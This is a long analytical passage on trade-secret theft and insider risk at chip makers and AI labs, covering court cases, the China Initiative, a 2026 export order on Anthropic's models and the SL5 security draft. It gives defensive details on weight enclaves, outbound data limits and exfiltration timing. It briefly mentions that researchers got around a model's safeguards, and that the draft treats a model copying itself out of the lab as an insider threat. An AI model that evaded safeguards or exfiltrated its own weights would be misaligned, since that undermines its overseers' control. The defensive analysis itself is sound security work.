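Taiwan passed its National Security Act in 1987, when martial law ended, to deal with subversion and infiltration. Legislators added offences in 2022 to protect technologies the government considers vital (Tseng and Huang, 2025, *Taiwan's National Security Act and National Core Key Technologies*). A court issued the first convictions under those provisions on 27 April 2026 (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*).

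| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC employee | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who destroyed evidence | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million (about $32,000) |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer of Chen Li-ming and Lu | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays the same total to TSMC and the treasury |

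The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Wu and Ko had not appealed, and Lu's appeal was still pending. Ko got the shortest prison term because he helped establish the facts. Chen Wei-chieh's files concerned the 14-angstrom process, which follows the 2-nanometre one. Some English-language reports wrongly call it 14-nanometre, a much older generation.

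The act has one offence for stealing these technologies for a foreign power and another for intending the secrets to be used abroad. The court applied the second, which carries three to ten years in prison, so prosecutors did not have to connect Chen to a foreign government. Helping a foreign company was enough. The judge said he had mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", WOKV reports. Ding's espionage convictions, by contrast, were overturned because they depended on a link to the Chinese government.

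Taiwanese law can also hold a company criminally liable when its staff steal another company's trade secrets at work, unless it did its utmost to prevent the theft. TIPLO (2026), a newsletter from a Taiwanese law firm, describes a ruling against a company whose employee used another firm's secrets in an internal presentation. The court held that the company had not done its utmost because it had taken no preventive measures. In the TSMC case, investigators found TSMC's secrets still in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage.

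Taiwanese investigators could search the supplier's files, whereas xAI lost its case against OpenAI before it could look for evidence at OpenAI. A rule like Taiwan's would give every lab that hires from a competitor a reason to check what its new staff bring with them. It would also make some labs wary of hiring from competitors, which would hurt engineers who have taken nothing.

Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee over the case and said it had found no evidence that 2-nanometre secrets had reached third parties. The company's shares were still down more than 4% a few days after the news (Fortune, 2025). For a company with annual sales of around $16 billion, losing TSMC's trust would cost far more than the fine.

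### ASML's losses

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, worked for ASML and for NXP, a Dutch chip maker. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced him to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for giving Russia technical help in breach of European Union sanctions. NV's *Prison time for Dutch man who leaked semiconductor designs to Russia* (2025), which wrongly calls him Dutch, reports that he spent more than four years downloading files he did not need for his work. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment, reports that he then shared files with a contact in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024. He had also advised the contact on setting up a chip production line.

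Prosecutors had asked for four years and alleged that Aksenov carried files to Russian intelligence officers in Moscow. The court acquitted him of taking files there on USB sticks and of receiving payment. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) reports that he said he kept confidential documents to maintain his professional knowledge. Ding described his notes in similar terms, and many engineers probably keep old files for the same reason. The court did not believe that Aksenov needed the files he kept, since many had nothing to do with his job.

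Some of the files were old, but the judge thought they would still be valuable to a country far behind in chip making, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*. Similarly, an AI lab's older methods may be of no use to its leading rival but might still help a developer two years behind.

In an earlier case, a Californian jury found in 2018 that XTAL, a start-up founded by former employees of ASML's American software business, had taken ASML's trade secrets. A court later awarded ASML $845 million, by which time XTAL was already bankrupt. Some press reports blamed Chinese espionage, but ASML's chief executive rejected this, saying a handful of employees had been trying to enrich themselves.

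ASML disclosed in its annual report for 2022 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It considered the loss immaterial to its business but warned that the theft might have broken export controls, and it reported the incident to the authorities, according to eeNews Europe. ASML did not say what the data was or how it discovered the theft, so outsiders can't judge whether the loss was as small as it suggested.

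### Working rules in chip plants

Chip companies describe their security only in general terms, since a full description would help thieves. They commonly ban personal phones and cameras from production areas, block USB ports, limit printing and log who opens confidential documents. TSMC told the court in the 0.13-micron case that it strictly controls remote connections and the office environment and has staff sign confidentiality agreements. Those agreements and the account logs later became evidence against Chen Wei-chieh.

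TSMC also rewards staff for looking after secrets. Since 2013 it has kept a register in which employees record their inventions and know-how, and it gives awards for the most valuable entries. The register helps the company prove in court that it owned a secret on a given date, and a similar one could have helped Google at Ding's trial.

Training is the easiest of these measures to count. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives a 94% completion rate for its Code of Conduct course in 2025. ASML has more than 40,000 employees, so over 2,400 did not finish it. The course covers conduct in general, and completing it is weak evidence of how people behave when a former colleague asks for a favour.

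Suppliers are harder to manage because they need some of the secrets. An equipment maker can't tune an etching machine without knowing something about the layer it will etch, and its engineers often work inside the customer's plant. Contracts can define what each side may see, and a customer can release the details through a single monitored channel. Chen Li-ming bypassed any such channel through friendships, and Wu and Ko had no business need to show him anything.

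### Whether secrecy kept rivals behind

More convictions can mean better detection or weaker prevention, and we can't tell which without knowing how many thefts go undetected. The time between the first theft and its discovery is a more useful measure. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's uploads. At TSMC, 23 months passed between the first known photographs and the report to the authorities, and Aksenov's downloading went on for more than four years. The companies with a long tradition of secrecy did no better than Google, although three cases are too few to rank them. An algorithmic secret could lose most of its value in two years, so a lab that took that long to discover a theft might do so only after the thief had finished using the secret.

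Outside investigations also uncover some suspected thefts. In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). No court has ruled on the charge.

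Rivals still took years to catch up, even with stolen material. SMIC, China's largest chip maker, paid TSMC $200 million and gave it shares in 2009 after a jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's secrets. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. That delay is poor evidence that TSMC's security was good, because export controls had kept ASML's best machines out of China and SMIC also had to learn to use the equipment it did have.

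Employees who leave can take more knowledge to a competitor than documents contain. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, moved to its Korean competitor Samsung in 2011, and Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order in 2015 that barred him from working there until the end of that year. By then Samsung had started making 14-nanometre chips ahead of TSMC's equivalent. Samsung had many other good engineers, so nobody can say how much of its lead came from him. TSMC now accuses a former executive, Lo Wei-jen, of taking secrets to Intel, and prosecutors are investigating.

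### What an AI lab could copy

A register of secrets would be cheap and would suit a lab well. Researchers who can't publish a discovery lose the credit they would have had at a university, and an internal award gives some of it back. The register should list only titles, dates and owners, because full descriptions of a lab's best ideas in one place would be an obvious target for spies.

A lab could also put a faint pattern identifying the user on every confidential page, so that a leaked photograph shows whose account opened the page. This would deter people like Wu and Ko more than someone using a borrowed password, so the lab would also need login keys that staff can't share by text message. For the few documents that describe a whole training recipe, a lab could require people to read them in a room without phones, on a computer with no remote access.

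Requiring AI researchers to do all their work on site would be very disruptive. Factory engineers have to be near their machines for much of the day, but AI researchers start experiments from home and check them at night, and labs that forbade this would lose some staff to labs that allowed it. Chip companies can also divide a process by step, so an engineer who works on etching needs few of the settings for cleaning. Training code is harder to divide because a change in one part often affects the others, and researchers need to run the whole program to test an idea. A lab could keep the general code open to its researchers and store the exact settings of its largest training runs separately, with access only for the few people who launch them.

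The biggest difference between chip makers and AI labs is publication. TSMC's engineers don't expect to publish their recipes, but many AI researchers chose their employer partly because it lets them publish. A lab that stops all publication may keep more secrets but attract fewer of the researchers who make the discoveries. Reviewing papers before release is a less drastic option, if the reviewers know which details are sensitive and answer within days.

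## Foreign-born researchers: the China Initiative and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Many of the researchers whose papers a lab might hold back are citizens of other countries, including countries that the US government suspects of stealing American technology. A lab could try to protect its secrets by keeping these researchers away from its most valuable models. In June 2026 a US government order briefly required Anthropic to do that. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of American research. Its results suggest what investigators find, and what harm they do, when they concentrate on one country.

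### How many people a nationality rule would affect

About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

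A rule about nationality would cover fewer than 70%, because that figure includes immigrants who have become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad. US export law also treats permanent residents ("green card" holders) and protected refugees like citizens, and classes everyone else as a "foreign person". Labs do not publish how many of their staff are foreign persons.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer awaiting trial over the hidden recorder in the OpenAI case, had a green card, as Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. A ban on foreign persons would therefore not have applied to him.

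### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the China Initiative in November 2018. It aimed mainly to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and to find researchers in universities and laboratories whom China had recruited to pass on technology. The Justice Department justified the focus on one country by saying about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

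The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so the fullest count comes from a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. It lists 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had allegedly hidden Chinese funding or jobs from a university or a US grant agency. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial when the database was published. That share looks low partly because many of the others were still awaiting trial or were in China, where US police could not arrest them.

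| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation | Convicted in 2021, sentenced to 20 years, freed in a 2024 prisoner exchange |
| Xiaorong You, chemist | Stealing formulas for drink-can coatings | Convicted of economic espionage in 2021 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about a Chinese talent programme and hiding income | Convicted in 2021, sentenced to two days already served and six months' home confinement |
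| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding a Chinese university post from NASA | Acquitted by a judge in 2021 after a hung jury |
| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Charges dropped in January 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese university post | Convicted on four counts in 2022, all later overturned |

Chen, a US citizen, spent a year under indictment. Prosecutors dropped the case after Energy Department officials told them that the grant rules had not required him to disclose the connections at issue, which they could have checked before arresting him. At Hu's trial, an FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly described Hu as linked to the Chinese military.

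The cases against Xu and You rested on specific secrets that somebody had stolen or tried to steal, but nobody charged the professors Hu, Chen or Tao with passing secrets to China. Their cases rested mostly on disclosure forms. Investigators had begun with each professor's connections, as they had with Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos. Hiding a second employer can be serious, because the grant agency or lab then does not know that somebody else may have a claim on the work. But scientists had long filled in these forms loosely, and universities had encouraged many of them to work with China.

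Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the programme in February 2022. He said he had found no racial bias in its cases, but that grouping them under the name of one country had made people believe the department held those with ties to China to a different standard. The department continued to prosecute Chinese espionage.

Some members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative. The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill. In 2025 House Republicans sought a revival through the bill that funds the Justice Department. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, but in August the president said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

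### What happened to scientists who stayed out of court

The initiative charged only a few dozen academics, but it frightened many more. In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these scientists, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to answer it, so the true percentages may be lower.

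Xie's group also counted actual departures, using the addresses on scientific papers to identify scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. A 2024 summary of this work from Stanford University reports that departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, growing anti-Asian hostility and better-paid jobs at Chinese universities came in the same years, so the initiative cannot account for all of the increase.

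Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by using CVs to compare Chinese students with students from other countries. They found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Most of this period came before the first research-integrity cases, so the study measures the effect of worsening relations in general.

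The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran its own inquiries at the same time. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the agency had asked universities about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues compared American life scientists who had written papers with researchers in China to those who had written papers with researchers elsewhere. After the inquiries began, citations to the first group's work fell relative to the second's.

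None of these studies covers AI labs, whose staff earn far more than professors and do not depend on federal grants. A well-paid engineer may put up with more suspicion than a junior professor, but also has more offers from abroad.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its best models because of a dispute about its customers. The company had released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work, and planned to give Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, only to selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

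On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied to its own foreign employees. Lutnick had not accused any of them of wrongdoing.

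Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, too little time to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Employees asked one another what to tell clients and what to believe, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

A second letter on 26 June lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). For the next four days, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could legally use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

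Lutnick withdrew the rest on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). None of these commitments mentions vetting employees, although the detailed terms are not public. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

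The order's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown, the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software over the internet was not an export if they received no underlying technology, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

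Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had already considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that the president signed on 2 June. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees the company had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere.

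A lab could enforce such a rule within hours, because an employer already holds its workers' immigration papers. Any loss of researchers might take longer to appear. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). No public figures show whether any did, and 18 days is a short time for researchers to leave their jobs and move.

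### How export law already treats foreign staff

US companies that make aircraft, chips and weapons have employed foreign engineers under export rules for decades. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A chip company that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India.

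The rule applies only to technology on the government's control lists or under a special order like Lutnick's. It does not cover published research or most ordinary engineering. A lab might therefore be legally allowed to show a foreign employee an extremely valuable unpublished training method.

Companies that do hold controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which covers who may see what, how the material is secured, how access is logged, how staff are screened and trained, and how compliance is checked. AI labs would need to log more than access to files because a model, unlike a set of aircraft designs, can produce new controlled information in answer to a question. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, as well as which files people open.

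The American rules on weapons exports, known as ITAR, are stricter, but one section offers a useful alternative to a nationality ban. It lets foreign companies authorised to hold American defence material screen employees from third countries for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China and Russia, rather than exclude them for their nationality alone. Such contacts include regular travel there, business ties, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

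That last item weakens the distinction. A Chinese engineer who phones her mother every week has continuing contact with a Chinese national. So does an American engineer married to a Chinese citizen, though a nationality rule would not apply to the American. If a lab adopts the contacts test, it has to separate ordinary family life from contact that gives someone leverage over the employee. Otherwise the test will exclude nearly the same people as a ban.

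### An engineer who moves from tier to tier

Suppose a US lab hires Mei, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, to make its data-processing software faster. Just Security proposes that vetting should increase with the harm an employee's access could do. For most jobs, the lab would only confirm her immigration status and check her name against the government's lists of restricted people and organisations. Mei passes these checks and starts work.

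A year later she wants to test unreleased models, which may be more capable and less restricted than the public ones. The lab now reviews her contacts. She visits her parents in Chengdu every winter and has no business interests there. Two years ago an official from a Chinese recruitment programme offered her a grant, which she declined. The lab sees no sign of divided loyalty and approves her access, but logs her queries. It keeps her out of tests that try to get weapons information from the model, because the answers might count as ITAR technical data. The US government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing such data with Chinese nationals.

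After three years the lab offers Mei a job moving model weights between data centres. Few people have this access, so the lab asks her to fill in a detailed questionnaire, judges her answers against guidelines like those for government clearances, and keeps checking her records afterwards. If the job involves controlled technology, the lab has to apply for a licence for her and keep her away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. The lab could also redesign the job so that she starts each transfer through a tool that never shows her the file, and a second person approves the transfer.

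Tom, an American colleague, applies for the same job. Export law requires no licence for him, but he could copy the weights just as easily. A lab that asks about foreign payments, debts and outside work should ask both of them. Otherwise it could comply with export law and still be exposed to a disloyal citizen.

California law also complicates the reviews. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, the lab must describe the inquiry in advance, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies cannot sensibly hand candidates a counterintelligence assessment. The federal government has offered to help labs with vetting, and it might be able to keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation.

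### Nationality as evidence of risk

Some governments have power over their citizens abroad. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. An officer may not need to cite the law to an engineer whose parents live in China, because the engineer already knows that the police can visit them. An honest employee could give in to that pressure, and even a good hiring interview would not reveal the risk.

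Foreign intelligence services also look for people with roots in their country. Xu Yanjun's officers invited a Chinese-born GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university in 2017 and later asked him for technical files. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia cultivated two Twitter employees. According to prosecutors, one of them, the Saudi citizen Ali Alzabarah, looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including those of the government's critics, and then fled to Saudi Arabia.

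Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Each year, about one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was identified as a spy, compared with one in 13.1 million people born in the country, a roughly sixfold difference. Some of that difference may arise because investigators look harder at immigrants, as the China Initiative did, but probably not all of it.

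Nationality is a poor screen even if foreign nationals are six times as likely as citizens to be recruited. Suppose they make up half of the imaginary lab of 2,000 people with two recruited employees. Banning them would exclude, on average, 1.7 of the two recruits and about 998 loyal people. The ban would remove half the lab, whereas the earlier screen wrongly flagged a tenth of loyal staff. The ban would still miss some recruits, and a foreign intelligence service that knew about it would concentrate on citizens.

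Restricting access to citizens would still leave a risk from insiders. The other man in the Twitter case, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Edward Snowden were all born in the United States. But almost only citizens have had access to government secrets, so most of the people who leaked them would be citizens however great the risk from foreigners. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, copied Google's files for his own start-up, a motive he shared with many American employees who steal from their employers.

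Discrimination law limits what a private lab may do on its own. Federal law bars most employers from treating workers differently because of national origin, and from preferring citizens to refugees and many green-card holders, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had used export rules as a reason to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

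A ban would also remove the people most likely to notice a foreign approach. The GE engineer Xu cultivated agreed to work with the FBI and kept corresponding with him, and Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer. Employees in that position need to believe that telling the company will not end their careers. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April 2026 for a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI workers; citizenship would not, however, protect the workers' parents from a visit by the police.

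## A vetting and access programme designed for AI labs: the SL5 standard

Because nationality is a poor guide to disloyalty, a lab may gain more by limiting how much damage any one employee could do. The most detailed public plan for this is a draft standard from March 2026. It matches the checks on each employee to what they can access, and it puts the most valuable models on servers that release data very slowly. The draft builds on advice RAND published two years earlier.

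### RAND's advice on staff

In RAND's 2024 report on model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues advised labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and start insider-threat programmes. In these programmes, security, legal and personnel staff share what they know about worrying behaviour, so that the same people learn of both a strange download and a bitter pay dispute.

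Reducing the number of people with access helps even if the lab cannot tell loyal staff from disloyal ones. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 39% with 500 such people and 2% with 20. The real gain would be smaller, because spies would concentrate on the 20.

RAND's strictest level also called for government-style clearances, which a private company cannot issue. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to close such gaps, with personnel security as one of five areas of work.

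### The attacker the draft assumes

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) tried to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a lab could build to. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that consults security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. In the draft, they thank Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

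The draft assumes RAND's strongest attacker, a state that spends up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. It is mainly meant for labs whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and a thief with a copy could automate research too. Constantin reports that the head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state espionage, thinks states already target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the cases at Google and TSMC make it plausible.

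The draft also protects research secrets, as well as the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the answers the model produces (which a rival could use to train an imitation). It treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

This first version covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with particular security features. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is ambitious, since Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. The task force is now building mock SL5 data centres with some of the labs, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. But the task force's host, a think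 tank, expects labs to automate much of their research before any of them reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### Five tiers of staff

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access at level 1 to looking after model weights at level 5. A separate document defines the levels in detail.

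| Level | Checks and monitoring | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, audits of accounts | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also to work under two-person authorisation and report travel |
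| 5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Also to follow special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, much more often than the government's old periodic reviews. It also rescreens anyone who moves up a level or whose monitoring raises a concern.

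Staff at all five levels fill in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances. This seems excessive for level 1, which would include people who run the canteen or design the website. The graduated checks that Just Security proposes, described earlier, are much lighter for most staff. A lab could start with those and use the long form only for level 3 and above.

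A private form is also weaker than the government's, because lying on the government's is a federal crime, while someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job. The restrictions on departing staff may also be weak, since California voids non-compete agreements.

Screening by tier makes a larger share of flags correct if the top tier is small. Suppose a lab has 40 people at level 5 and a foreign service has recruited one of them. The hypothetical screen applied earlier to a whole lab, which catches 80% of recruits and wrongly flags 10% of loyal staff, would on average flag 0.8 recruits and 3.9 loyal people. About one flag in six would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 for the whole lab. The lab would also have about five people to investigate instead of 200, which would make it much easier to be thorough and discreet.

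It may be hard to keep level 5 that small. Staff can use the SL5 network only from a "Red Zone", a shielded, windowless area that only level 5 staff may enter without an escort. Level 4 staff need a level 5 colleague with them the whole time. If 300 researchers have to work on the network, the lab must either promote them all to level 5 or find them escorts. With 340 people at level 5 and still one recruit among them, only about one flag in 43 would be right. The draft gives no estimate of how many people a lab would need at level 5, which could decide whether the scheme is practical.

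### Isolated servers and two-person approval

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights of the most dangerous models are stored in "Weight Enclaves", separate groups of servers that are each in a single building. All work that needs the weights, including training and answering queries, happens inside an enclave. Researchers outside an enclave can send the model questions and receive answers.

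Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside. Nobody may type code into a live session, because a few lines could copy the weights to an unauthorised location.

Any sensitive operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of them from level 5. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting the key that unlocks the weights. The lab picks a random number, gives it to one person, and gives the other the key minus that number. The two numbers add up to the key, but neither reveals anything about it alone, provided the arithmetic wraps round like a clock's. A manager in a hurry then cannot waive the two-person rule, as he could if it were only a written policy.

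Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly by the weakness of private vetting. They call their tiers the strongest approximation to government clearances that a private company can feasibly manage, but their first open question is whether any private vetting could be good enough. If it is not, a lab should expect that at least one of its most trusted people may be working for somebody else, and design its servers accordingly.

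### A limit on outgoing data

An enclave's last defence is a cap on how fast data can leave it. Hardware enforces the cap, so it still works if a thief has taken over the software undetected. The draft leaves each lab to choose a figure that suits the size of its models.

If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the connection is limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to transfer them. The transfer would use the whole connection, so nobody else in the lab would get an answer from the model during that time. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid notice would need about 50 years.

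A thief could shorten the 185 days by storing each weight less precisely. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would reduce the time to 46 days, and the stolen model would probably still work nearly as well. The lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the weights.

The limit also restricts legitimate work. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second produces about 200 bytes a second of uncompressed text. Dividing each limit by 200 bytes a second gives the number of agents that could send out everything they write.

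| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Agents that could write at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 625 |
| 8 megabits (1 megabyte) per second | 23 days | 5,000 |
| 16 megabits per second | 12 days | 10,000 |

A lab that uses thousands of agents for research would soon want a higher limit, and each increase would help a thief just as much. To send out less, the draft suggests that the enclave could discard a model's intermediate reasoning and release only its conclusions, or that the best model could plan experiments for weaker models outside to carry out. The draft notes that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the answers people need.

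A limit on data does not protect algorithmic secrets. A 5,000-word description of a training method is about 30 kilobytes and would pass through the 1-megabit connection in a quarter of a second.

### The work that still depends on people

The description of that method probably never needs to be in an enclave. Researchers write it on the wider SL5 network, which has no internet connection, so they cannot email it home. But they can still repeat it to a friend from memory.

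The draft bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from Red Zones, so a recorder like the one at OpenAI would be harder to bring in and use there. A lab would still have to persuade its staff, including its executives, to hold sensitive conversations inside, and some may talk in the corridor instead to avoid a long walk through two sets of interlocking doors. The draft also lets a lab follow fewer of the building rules if it mainly wants to protect weights, and a lab that did so would rely even more on its staff being discreet.

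Weights also leave enclaves legitimately. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other over a network, so a lab that wants to move a model to another building has to put it on an encrypted drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. The limit on outgoing data does not apply to the drive, and protection depends on the encryption, the two people who carry the drive and whoever holds the keys.

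The people who review code for the enclaves are just as important. A tired reviewer who signs a program without reading it could let in software the system is meant to keep out. An attacker might try to bribe a reviewer rather than a researcher, because reviewers are paid less and the same bribe would be more tempting. A lab that adopts the standard should treat reviewing as one of its most sensitive roles and give reviewers enough time to do the work properly.

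### What the labs report about themselves

No lab has publicly shown that it comes close to meeting the SL5 draft, though several use parts of it. When Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including the two-person approval and data limit mentioned earlier and a list of approved software for staff computers.

Anthropic had changed the standard days earlier. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined to include anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this removed many of the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic considered the change minor, and the exclusion was still in place in its August 2026 risk report. This disclosure is useful because few companies publicly admit which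 of their own staff could probably steal from them.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend protection at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and at SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up AI research. These are recommendations for the whole industry, not commitments by Google, and the company warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether competitors did the same. The framework includes little about how Google vets the people who work on its models, although the Ding case revealed a good deal about how it monitored them.

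Meta published the weights of many of its earlier models, so for years it had less to protect. In 2025 it began hiring star researchers for a new group, and press reports described them working near the chief executive's office in an area that only certain badges could open. Such an area keeps out curious colleagues and makes overheard conversations less likely, but it does not protect against a disloyal member of the group. OpenAI's measures, described earlier, also include restricted spaces.

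Almost all of this comes from the companies. Outside auditors do check them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under general security standards such as ISO 27001. These audits confirm that a company manages its security in an orderly way and has the controls it claims to have, but they don't test whether those controls would stop a bribed engineer. A better test would be for outside specialists to play the part of an employee recruited by an attacker, starting with a real badge and account, and see how far they got.

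The SL5 draft has the same weakness for now. A lab's own chief security officer would certify that its buildings meet the standard, much as Y-12's contractors assessed themselves before the break-in. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification means much.

### Confidential reports to regulators

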